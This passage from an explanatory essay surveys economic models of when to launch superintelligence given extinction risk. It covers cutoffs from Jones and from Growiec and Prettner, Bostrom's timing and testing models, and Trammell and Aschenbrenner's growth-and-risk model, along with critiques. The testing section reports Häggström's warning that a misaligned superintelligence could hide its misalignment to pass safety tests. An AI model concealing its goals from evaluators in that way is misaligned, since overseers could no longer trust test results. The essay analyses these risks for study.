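Jones's planner accepts a 4.9 percent risk at γ = 2 with much slower growth, so the scenarios can't explain why these cutoffs are so low. The cutoffs differ because the models value life differently. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level, which puts subsistence at roughly a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption.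 For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is $17 million, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses.

Using Jones's value of 6 and leaving the rest of the baseline unchanged raises the cutoff for immediate extinction from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. Certain extinction becomes acceptable after about 63 years instead of 196. At γ = 2, the cutoff is nearly 8 percent. The logarithmic case changes much less, because in that case a year of life is worth only about 11 years of consumption under Growiec and Prettner's method.

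Growiec and Prettner's method avoids the absurd implication of Jones's formula that very poor people would be better off dead. But nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth $17 million, and Jones's figure at least comes from choices people make about risk. A planner with γ above 1 is still far more cautious than one with logarithmic utility, but the finding that such a planner should almost always decline depends more on how Growiec and Prettner value life than on how they think AI could fail.

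Their paper also makes the gamble look better than it should by comparing a takeover only with 1.75 percent growth. Its own list of outcomes includes a powerful AI that stays under human control and speeds up growth somewhat. If controlled AI could deliver 5 percent growth, the 16 percent cutoff would fall to about 10 percent. On the other hand, the paper leaves out the medical gains that raise Jones's cutoffs so much.

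Growiec and Prettner say that a more patient population would accept a higher risk of immediate extinction. Their figures show this under logarithmic utility, where the highest acceptable risk rises from 34 percent at a 5 percent discount rate to 69 percent at 1 percent. At γ = 1.5, which puts a ceiling on utility, their figures mostly show the reverse, with the highest acceptable risk falling from 0.28 percent at a 3 percent discount rate to 0.08 percent at 0.2 percent. This agrees with Jones's result for a singularity without medical gains. A patient planner can wait for ordinary growth to bring people close to the ceiling.

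Growiec and Prettner say that using this utility function for extinction risk is largely unexplored, and they ask readers to treat their results with caution. Nobody knows whether people's attitudes to risk, or to uneven consumption over time, are a good guide to how humanity should treat its own extinction. Their model also takes growth rates as given, so it can't be used to determine how fast an economy with advanced AI should grow.

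They also consider whether AI might protect humanity from other dangers, for example by designing vaccines or enforcing nuclear disarmament. Such protection would favour building AI under any of their assumptions. They doubt it would change the answer, because AI could just as well make those dangers worse, and because they believe the extinction risk from AI is several orders of magnitude larger than the risks it could remove.

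## How long to wait while AI becomes safer

A risk cutoff is based on a choice between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. The planner can also wait for safety research to lower the risk, but meanwhile people keep dying of cancer, old age and other causes that a successful superintelligence might have prevented.

### Waiting under a background danger

The simplest model of this choice considers only whether humanity survives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) credits it to Binder (2021). Until someone launches a superintelligence, humanity faces a state risk, the background hazard b from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered viruses. Launching at time t carries a transition risk, the probability p(t) of causing extinction, which falls as safety work continues. A successful launch removes the background hazard.

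The planner should wait as long as another year raises the chance of a successful launch by a larger proportion than b. Suppose that b is 0.1 percent a year and that safety work cuts the launch risk by a tenth each year. At a risk of 10 percent, waiting a year brings it down to 9 percent. The chance of success rises from 90 to 91 percent, a gain of 1.1 percent in return for a background danger of 0.1 percent, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. At a risk of 1 percent, another year brings it down to 0.9 percent. The gain is then only about 0.1 percent, the same as the background danger, and it's time to launch. In general, if p falls at a proportional rate s, the planner launches when it reaches

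p* = b / (b + s).

If b never falls, extinction is certain in the long run without a superintelligence, so this planner always launches one eventually, even if safety work can't remove most of the risk.

An individual faces a much larger background hazard than humanity does. Someone with 40 years left to live has roughly a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, 25 times the hazard in the example. Putting 2.5 percent into the same formula raises the launch threshold from 1 percent to 20 percent. Using the individual's hazard instead of humanity's accounts for most of the difference between Binder's model and Bostrom's.

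### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today, and his basic model maximises their expected remaining years of life. He puts this at 40 years without superintelligence, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He assumes that with superintelligence, rejuvenation medicine would give people of every age the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

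If the choice is between launching now and never launching, with a probability x that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97 percent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the cutoff is 98.6 percent. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them otherwise, it is 33 percent.

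Bostrom compares the decision to risky surgery for a heart patient who will soon die without it. In reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, he writes that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". But the patient might do well to postpone the operation if surgeons are improving quickly. Similarly, a planner who faces a 90 percent risk, which is below the cutoff, may still do far better by waiting.

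### The launch threshold

Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before a successful launch and m₁ the rate after it. Someone who lives through the launch can then expect 1/m₁ more years. Suppose that the launch risk is p and falls at a proportional rate s. Waiting one more year has three effects, to a close approximation:

1. The launch risk falls by s × p, which is worth s × p/m₁ years of life.
2. People get to live that year, which is worth 1 year.
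3. A fraction m₀ of people die before the launch and lose the (1 − p)/m₁ years they could have expected from it.

The planner launches when the first two no longer exceed the third:

s × p/m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p)/m₁.

Multiplying by m₁ and solving for p gives the launch threshold

p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s).

Bostrom's appendix states the rule as a date. If the risk starts at p₀, the best time to launch is

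t* = (1/s) × ln[p₀(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)],

which is exactly how long the risk takes to fall from p₀ to p*. If the risk is already below p*, the planner launches at once. When m₁ is close to zero, the threshold is Binder's formula with m₀ in place of b.

The following example is not in Bostrom's paper. If m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400, s = 0.5 and the starting risk is 20 percent, the threshold is 0.0243/0.525, or about 4.6 percent, and the risk takes 2.9 years to fall that far. Because s is a continuous rate, s = 0.5 means the risk falls by 39 percent a year. If the risk instead fell by 50 percent a year (s = 0.69), the threshold would be 3.4 percent and the wait would be 2.6 years.

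The waits below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the thresholds follow from the formula:

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch threshold | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
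| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress lead to an early launch. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent a year, waiting a year isn't worthwhile, because it reduces the risk by half a percentage point while 2.5 percent of people die. If the risk falls by 99 percent a year, waiting is extremely valuable, but a year is enough. The longest waits come at rates in between. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula's longest wait is 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year.

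A short wait can therefore be a sign of danger. When safety work makes progress of only 1 percent a year, the planner launches AI immediately despite a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, because safety work would reduce that risk too slowly to justify waiting.

The exact launch date is also not very important, because waiting past the best date lowers life expectancy only slightly at first. If a 20 percent risk falls by half each year, the planner launches after 2.6 years at a risk of 3.4 percent. One forum commenter asked what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. By the formula for life expectancy in Bostrom's appendix, they could wait 8.3 years and launch at a risk of about 0.06 percent, so a modest concern for anything besides one's own lifespan can reduce the launch risk by a factor of more than 50.

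### Impatience, better lives and fear of losing what one has

Bostrom then changes what people want from their future, first by discounting later years. At a rate of 3 percent, 1,400 years of life expectancy is worth about 33 years of present life, compared with 18 for the original 40. People gain much less from launching, so without safety progress the cutoff drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. With safety progress, the planner waits longer, and the cutoff becomes (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + s), where ρ is the discount rate.

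Next, he supposes that each year after a successful launch is twice as good as a year now. Delay then also postpones a better life, so the planner launches sooner. Finally, he takes into account that people value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. Few, for example, would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. He models this by applying the kind of curved utility function that economists use for consumption to discounted years of life. He sets its curvature at 0.26, a typical value in health economics. This change makes the planner more cautious again.

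Here is how the best wait changes when the risk falls by 10 percent a year:

| Assumptions | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Add a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also make later life twice as good | none | 6.7 years |
| Also add aversion to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

These choices hardly matter when safety progress is faster, but they matter a great deal when it is slow. If the risk starts at 20 percent and halves each year, the wait is between 1.9 and 2.6 years in all four cases. If it starts at 50 percent and falls by 0.1 percent a year, the planner with no discount rate launches immediately, while the one with a 3 percent discount rate waits 142 years. Nobody alive today would benefit from a launch that late, so for the people this planner is meant to serve, it is effectively the same as never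 launching.

People have to survive the launch to enjoy the better life that follows, so even the prospect of an infinitely good life doesn't justify taking a risk that a short wait would greatly reduce. With a 3 percent discount rate and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year, the risk threshold for launching can never rise above 34 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the planner would still wait more than three and a half years.

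Greater impatience can either lengthen or shorten the wait, depending on how good life is afterward. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent. If life after the wait is no better than life now, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life afterward is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person wants the improvement sooner.

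Risk aversion delays the launch less than one might expect. In the last case in the table, the planner who starts at 50 percent launches at a risk of 20.6 percent. The curvature of 0.26 is far below the values of 1 or 2 that economists debate for consumption. At a curvature of 1 or more, immediate death would have infinitely negative utility, and the planner would not launch on the first day at any risk above zero.

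### Letting Jones's planner wait

Jones's models don't include this kind of safety progress. Houlden's extension lets the planner pause while AI becomes safer. After a correction in August 2025, it gives optimal pauses longer than zero.

In Jones's one-time gamble, waiting can be better than launching now even when the risk is already acceptable. With γ = 2, growth of 10 percent a year and no medical gains, his planner prefers launching to never launching if the extinction risk is below 4.9 percent. If the risk is 4 percent today and falls by a tenth each year (an assumption added here for illustration), the best launch date in Jones's model is about 11 years away, when the risk is 1.2 percent. The planner gives up 11 years of fast growth, but the lower risk is worth it because extra consumption adds so little to utility when γ is 2.

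Medical gains shorten the wait but don't eliminate it. If AI also halves mortality, Jones's cutoff for existential risk is 29 percent. But if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls over time, the planner would wait about 13 years and launch when it is just under 5 percent. Anyone who uses the 29 percent cutoff to argue for launching now is assuming that waiting wouldn't make AI safer.

With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's planner would launch at a much higher risk, between 15 and 19 percent if quality of life is no better afterward. Life extension is worth more to this planner because it adds many more years, and because the model has no births to replace the people who die during the wait.

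### A pause after the system exists

In the model so far, the risk falls at a steady rate and the planner can launch at any time. In reality, nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, and safety research may go faster at some stages than at others. Bostrom therefore divides the future into the time before AI is capable enough to launch and a deliberate pause after that point. He says the first phase ends when artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, but he doesn't distinguish precisely between AGI and superintelligence.

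Before the system exists, researchers can study only weaker precursors and don't know which designs will matter. Afterwards, they can examine the system itself, test it in confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at this point, which he calls a safety windfall, followed by diminishing returns once researchers have solved the easier problems. In a typical scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five more years and 2 percent after that.

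The best pauses in four of his scenarios are as follows. They differ in how long people have to wait for the system, and the starting risk is the risk of an immediate launch today, which falls by 5 percent a year until the system arrives:

| Starting risk | System exists now | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months | none |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 9.4 months | 3.6 months | 3.6 months |
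| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 11.1 months |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

Pauses of 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years keep recurring because Bostrom's rates of progress drop at those times. A slower rate means a higher launch threshold, so a planner who was willing to wait the day before a drop may launch the day after. The exact lengths therefore depend on where he placed the drops. The general pattern, in which the planner waits through the fast period and launches soon after it ends, requires only that such a period exist.

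Even then, the launch is far from safe. The risk falls by slightly less than half over the first 1.3 years, so a planner who already has the system and starts with a 20 percent risk launches with a risk of about 10 percent.

Bostrom also lets the planner speed up the first phase, and the best choice is then to hurry. In the scenario where the system would arrive in ten years with a starting risk of 20 percent, a planner at the normal pace launches after 10.3 years. A planner with full control skips the ten years, pauses for 1.3 years and launches nine years earlier. This raises the launch risk, calculated from Bostrom's rates, from 8.3 percent to about 10.5 percent. The earlier launch is worth the added risk for people who would otherwise face a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year.

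Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on two assumptions that he doesn't estimate from data. The windfall must be large, and someone must be able to hold back a finished system for a year or more, which may be difficult if competitors are close behind. If the pause fails, a society that hurried through the first phase has lost the safety work that a slower approach would have allowed and gets nothing in return. Bostrom lists many ways a pause can misfire and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

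### If people start dying sooner or later

The background death rate could rise before the launch, because AI just short of superintelligence might help terrorists make biological weapons or provoke a war between great powers. If the system is available now and the starting risk is 20 percent, a doubling of mortality during the pause shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

Medicine could have the opposite effect. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which ordinary annual mortality falls to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, and superintelligence can't lengthen lives any further. If the starting risk is 80 percent, the best pause rises from 6.3 years to 18. With a discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of 3, it is almost 34 years. The planner still launches eventually, but only because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would also make life better.

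A much smaller medical advance would also justify waiting longer. In the basic model with risk falling by 10 percent a year, doubling people's remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years without superintelligence would lower the launch threshold from 19 to 10 percent. Bostrom thinks AI short of superintelligence is unlikely to reduce mortality quickly, since new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world. But he notes that waiting could make sense as soon as people could foresee such treatments, even before anyone received them. Some forum critics complained that he treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case when it is the main alternative to his proposal. They have a point, because his central results assume that nothing except superintelligence will do much about ageing.

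### Launching when the tests look good

A planner with a fixed launch date ignores anything researchers learn before then. Bostrom's most elaborate model instead uses a launch policy that depends on test results.

The system's initial risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the planner considers all seven values equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk as before. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the planner revises the probabilities of the seven initial values and decides whether to launch or wait.

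By the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has dropped from 50 percent to 40. Under Bostrom's rule, a pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, and a fail raises it to about 64. One result is seldom enough, because a system with a 10 percent risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20 percent risk passes eight times in ten. These tests are therefore useful mainly for catching systems that are clearly terrible.

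In the scenario where the system exists now and later progress is slow, the planner launches after 1.4 years on average if the true starting risk is 1 percent and after 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. Averaged over all seven possible starting risks, testing delays the launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a similar scenario with faster later progress, testing brings the launch forward by two years, and the risk rises slightly, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. The planner is better off in both cases because testing lets it launch safer systems early and hold back riskier ones.

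The remaining risks are still very high, partly because Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and rather weak. But he also makes an optimistic assumption, that a dangerous system is always more likely to fail a test than a safe one. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of Bostrom and of Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, Olle Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment. If the most dangerous systems were the most likely to pass, a run of good results would reassure the planner when the danger was greatest.

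### How much depends on steady progress and 1,400 years

Even with several phases, Bostrom assumes that safety improves smoothly and at a rate known in advance. Alignment research might instead make little difference until someone finds a solution. Suppose the launch risk stays at 50 percent until then, and researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of finding a solution that removes the risk. The planner launches only once the risk is below 19 percent, the same threshold as when the risk falls smoothly by 10 percent a year, and so waits for the breakthrough.

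The average wait would also be about the same, at nine and a half years, but there would be a one-in-eight chance of still waiting after 20 years. However, the eventual launch would be safe, whereas the planner with smooth progress launches at a 19 percent risk. The decision is harder when nobody knows whether a solution exists, and no fixed launch date is a good guide then. Each year without a solution should lower the planner's hopes of finding one, and the planner may eventually give up and launch at a 50 percent risk, after many people have died waiting.

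Forum critics also called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and one suggested that a million years would have made immediate launch the answer in nearly every case. That isn't true of the timing model. With risk falling by 10 percent a year, replacing 1,400 years with a million raises the launch threshold only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent. With 200 years, the threshold is 15 percent. Even if rejuvenation arrived 20 years after the launch instead of immediately, the threshold would be about 18 percent. Once the extra life is long enough, the planner's main concern is surviving to receive it, so making it longer changes little.

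The assumption that superintelligence would defeat ageing at all matters more. If life expectancy rose only from 40 to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 6 percent.

### Preferences, consent and a disturbing trade

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies in the launch. Another forum critic pointed out that the basic model would then justify a launch that is certain to kill 90 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, because the average of 140 years is far more than 40. The model still justifies this launch when it includes Bostrom's aversion to risk, with a curvature of 0.26.

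A defender could reply that if nobody knows who will survive, each person faces the same odds as in a 90 percent gamble with extinction. That is true, but it may be a reason to distrust the original gamble. Most people would refuse to kill nine strangers so that a tenth could live for centuries, and adding up years of life gives no reason to refuse. The model also assumes that death is the worst outcome, so it leaves out futures in which people survive under the control of a cruel AI or a cruel person who owns one.

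Häggström objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He considers it paternalistic to tell people that they are confused about what they really want, and he rejects paternalism that accepts a 95 percent risk of killing everyone for a chance at longer lives. He would require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he calls Bostrom's silence on consent elitist.

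A commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made a similar complaint about the surgery comparison, arguing that a patient decides whether to have an operation, but here a planner decides for everyone. The commenter added that people also want their children to be happy, the world not to end and their surroundings to remain comprehensible. Bostrom replied that analysing a patient's options need not take away the patient's right to choose, and that the same goes for humanity. He also said that people care about their parents as well as their children, and that the parents would benefit from an earlier launch. He agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis.

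His reply on consent is fair in that his model can't settle who should decide, but it gives up the strongest part of the comparison with surgery. Surgery with a high risk of death is acceptable because the patient has agreed to it, while a launch that went wrong would also kill people who had refused. People would also have different reasons to agree, since the old and the sick have less time to wait than the young and healthy.

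Another critic argued that if earlier generations had followed this reasoning, they might have risked humanity's survival on faint hopes of immortality, and nobody would be here now. The basic model does rule out the faintest hopes, since launching for a 1,400-year life requires at least a 3 percent chance of success. But the required chance falls as the promised life gets longer. For a million-year life, a 1 in 25,000 chance would be enough to prefer launching to never launching, provided that waiting couldn't improve the odds.

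Häggström also suspects that Bostrom's narrow framing gives him deniability, because he can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies while others use the paper to justify racing ahead. Bostrom told his forum critics that he doesn't endorse this view as the whole truth and considers it part of a more plausible view. When one of them predicted that people would quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration, he conceded that this was plausible.

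## When slower progress raises total risk

In Jones's models, a society that never builds AI runs no risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that it would still have nuclear weapons and the means to engineer viruses. Unless something lowers the yearly risk from these, a stagnant society will eventually destroy itself. Aschenbrenner argues in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is growth that leads to safety."

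Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that sends the world back to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger might then be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biological hazards again. After enough repeats, one would presumably end in catastrophe. The argument leaves out natural causes, which have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any year, according to an estimate they cite.

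### Time spent at each level of danger

Suppose that technology passes through a series of levels, each with its own hazard rate. The total hazard X is the hazard at each level multiplied by the years spent there, added up over all the levels:

X = δ₁T₁ + δ₂T₂ + δ₃T₃ + …

The chance of getting through them all is e^(−X). If technology A rises smoothly instead of in steps, the sum becomes

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA,

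where Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances as it passes level A. Because speed is in the denominator, a society that has to cross every level anyway lowers its total risk by crossing them faster.

In an example with invented numbers, the present level of technology has a hazard rate of 0.1 percent a year and the next level 0.3 percent, after which new inventions make the world safe. At the normal pace each level lasts 50 years, so X is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20 and the total risk is 18 percent. At double the pace each level lasts 25 years, so X is 0.10 and the total risk is 9.5 percent. A society could also stop at the present level permanently.

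| Chance of catastrophe by | Normal pace | Double pace | Stop at the present level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 50 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Year 100 | 18% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Year 200 | 18% | 9.5% | 18% |
| Year 1,000 | 18% | 9.5% | 63% |

The fast society looks more dangerous for decades. By year 50 it has accumulated about twice as much risk as the others, because it reached the more dangerous level 25 years early. The society at the normal pace reaches the same total risk as the fast one around year 67, and the one that stopped only in year 100.

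So the choice depends on how far ahead people look. In their slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that in this model it is concern for the short term that can justify slowing down, even though many people who worry about humanity's long-term future want technology to slow down. In the example, a planner who values only survival and discounts the future at 2 percent a year would narrowly prefer to stop, but at 1 percent the same planner would choose the double pace.

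The example assumes that technology eventually reaches a safe level. If the hazard rate never fell towards zero, catastrophe would be certain at the normal pace, so a temporary speed-up could not raise the total risk, though it might bring the catastrophe sooner. The example also assumes that all technologies advance together. If a dangerous technology arrived ten years early but all later technologies stayed on schedule, people would be exposed to the danger for ten more years, and the total risk would rise.

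### Why a richer society may be a safer one

So far, nothing in the model gives a reason to expect a safe level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer wealth as the reason. In many countries, pollution rose with industrialisation and fell once people were rich enough to pay for clean air, a pattern economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner propose an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which the hazard rate rises and then falls for much the same reason.

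In their 2024 model, A is the most that people could consume, and a planner chooses the fraction x that they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on it or by doing without risky products. Consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard rate is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how quickly technology adds to the danger and β how strongly sacrifices reduce it. With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard, and giving up half of consumption cuts it by three quarters. A society that doubles its technology and keeps its consumption unchanged therefore halves its hazard.

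While people are poor, the planner sets x at 1, giving up no consumption for safety, and lets the hazard rise. As they get richer, the planner starts to trade consumption for safety, which is a luxury good, like health in Hall and Jones's model. The simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today, peaks at just under 0.2 percent some 25 years from now and then declines. This gives humanity about a 65 percent chance, from today onward, of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making.

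With γ = 1.5 and technology growing by 2 percent a year, the formulas imply that the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. It falls this slowly even though people give up most of the gains from technology for safety, which limits long-run consumption growth to 0.8 percent a year.

Faster growth also lowers the risk because people who expect to be much richer later have more to lose, so the planner sacrifices more for safety before the extra income arrives. This doesn't require any special concern for future generations, since the hazard eventually declines at any positive discount rate when γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the effect of a richer society with that of a more patient one, because both put more value on the future relative to present consumption.

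Whether humanity has any chance of lasting survival depends on two conditions:

- Sacrifices must be able to outrun the danger, which means that β must be larger than α. Otherwise the hazard can fall to zero only if consumption does too.
- The curvature of utility, γ, must be above 1. The value of the future then has a ceiling while the value of another 1 percent of consumption keeps shrinking, so the planner keeps buying safety. At γ = 1 the hazard falls too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe, and below 1 it levels off above zero.

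The second condition may not hold, because the evidence on risk-taking and the value of life fits a γ near 1 at least as well as a γ of 2. A planner with γ above 1 accepts very little extinction risk in Jones's models, and is also the only planner whose safety spending makes long-term survival possible in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. The two results are compatible, because Jones asks how much risk people should take for more consumption, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether the growth that brings the consumption also makes people safer.

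Growth can continue forever and still be too slow to prevent a catastrophe. With the values in the simulation, if technology grew only as fast as the fourth power of time, the hazard would not fall quickly enough and catastrophe would be certain. Any steady percentage growth rate is fast enough in the long run.

### How the argument changed after 2019

Aschenbrenner's first draft, from 2019, had more moving parts. Scientists and workers chose between producing consumption and producing safety, and population growth drove the supply of ideas. The result depended on what happened to the hazard when a society doubled both its total consumption and its total output of safety:

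- If the hazard fell, spending a constant share on safety was enough for survival.
- If it stayed the same, a constant share led to eventual catastrophe, but a planner with γ above 1 would raise the share and could survive.
- If it rose moderately, the hazard could follow the Kuznets curve.
- If it rose too steeply and new ideas became much harder to find, nothing could prevent eventual catastrophe.

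Aschenbrenner (2020) concluded that faster growth during the dangerous period would raise the risk at first but improve the odds of survival in the long run. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives the intuition that faster growth may make each year more dangerous but leaves fewer dangerous years before society is rich enough to prioritize safety.

The 2024 version drops the scientists and workers and takes the path of technology as given. This makes it easier to separate the effect of wealth, which requires wise policy, from the effect of spending less time in danger, which does not. The 2024 model also makes the danger depend on technology and adds risks that come from developing it. In the abstract of the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate that minimises total risk is "typically positive and may easily be high".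 Below that rate, faster growth would make people richer and safer.

### When speed is itself the danger

*Securing posterity*, in Works in Progress, recounts that some physicists feared the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. That transition risk was over within moments, but the state risk from nuclear arsenals has lasted ever since. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn in which one ball may destroy humanity. If each draw carries its own risk, total risk depends on how many balls people draw.

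Speed matters only if it changes the risk of each draw. In the 2024 model, the hazard rate is proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress and ζ (zeta) measures how sharply danger rises with speed. A society that goes twice as fast spends half as long on each stretch of progress, so the total risk of that stretch is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). When ζ = 1, as in Jones's Russian roulette, the two effects cancel and speed makes no difference. Stopping would still help, because people would never draw the remaining balls. When ζ is above 1, going faster makes each step more dangerous, perhaps because people run several experiments before they have understood the results of the last one.

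When there is both state risk and transition risk, there can be a growth rate that minimises total risk. According to a passage from the December 2025 version, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), this rate can be finite if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. It is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not the paper's own, shows why. Let x now stand for the yearly growth rate of technology, and let the hazard rate be

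s + a × x^k,

where s is state risk and the second term is the danger that comes from speed. The time needed for a given amount of progress is proportional to 1/x, so the total risk of that progress is proportional to

s/x + a × x^(k−1).

The first term falls as progress gets faster. If k is above 1, the second term rises, and the total is lowest at

x* = (s / (a(k−1)))^(1/k).

With s = 0.0001, a = 0.04 and k = 2, x* is the square root of 0.0025, or 5 percent a year:

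| Growth of technology | Hazard rate per year | Years to double technology | Total risk per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010% | 69 | 0.72% |
| 2% | 0.012% | 35 | 0.40% |
| 5% | 0.020% | 14 | 0.28% |
| 10% | 0.050% | 7 | 0.35% |
| 30% | 0.370% | 2.3 | 0.85% |

A society growing at 2 percent a year would be safer if it sped up, and one growing at 30 percent would be safer if it slowed down. The safest growth rate depends on numbers that nobody has measured. It would be 16 percent a year if state risk were ten times as high, and 1.6 percent if state risk were a tenth as high.

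In the paper's 2024 form, the hazard vanishes when progress stops if ζ is above zero, so a complete halt is always safest. In the illustration, the safest pace is above zero because s remains even when progress stops. But the illustration leaves out the planner's choice to spend more on safety as danger rises, which matters a great deal in the paper.

Once the planner has begun to put effort into safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ−1). With β = 2 and γ = 2, that limit is 3. Suppose ζ = 2, so that the hazard rises with the square of speed. If safety effort stays fixed, doubling the speed doubles the risk of that stretch of progress. If the planner adjusts safety effort in response, doubling the speed cuts that risk by about a fifth.

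This result depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new viruses works equally well however many laboratories are operating, so it costs less to run the experiments together and monitor for a shorter time. But every laboratory needs its own protective equipment, so running the experiments together saves nothing on that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overemphasises shared measures such as monitoring, and they call the model "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk. For AI, a method for checking a system's goals might protect every developer who used it, but someone would still have to test each new system.

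### How well the argument fits AI

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write about technology in general. *AI acceleration*, in the newsletter Faster, please!, applies their argument directly to AI. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less time exposed to AI's risks. It also says that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all", which goes well beyond what their model supports.

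The case for faster progress depends partly on how much state risk it would remove. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year, matching a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. In their simulation, a sudden ten-year leap in all technology raises the chance of long-term survival by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65 percent. If the leap itself carried more than about a 1.1 percent chance of extinction, it would do more harm than good. Many people who worry about AI put the danger well above that.

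The comparison changes if a successful superintelligence would end all other dangers, rather than just advance technology by ten years. In the simulation, humanity has a 35 percent chance of destroying itself without superintelligence, so a planner who cared only about survival would accept up to a 35 percent risk from building it rather than never build it. But this is only a weak argument against a pause, since waiting ten more years would add only about one percentage point of background risk.

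A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, suggested that the world may now be at the foot of a "risk mountain". If present risk is low and the peak ahead is very high, stagnation might be better than further growth. In the model, stagnation is worse over an unlimited time, but it can be safer for a very long time. For example, if the present hazard is 0.01 percent a year and getting past the peak carries a 20 percent total risk, a society that stagnates is safer for more than 2,200 years. Such a society could also sign arms treaties or improve its defences against pandemics without any growth in technology, which would weaken even the long-run case against stagnation.

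The effect of speeding up also depends on whether the danger from AI builds up over time or comes from the step itself. Some AI risk is state risk, which builds up over time. If anyone can use a widely available model to design a virus, the danger lasts until there is a good defence. Passing quickly through that period would help, provided that whatever comes next is safer. The main fear about superintelligence is a transition risk, which comes from the step itself, since building a misaligned one could be fatal however quickly people got there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an AI with "unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk. Speeding up does nothing to lower this risk, and raises it if researchers need the time to make the step safer.

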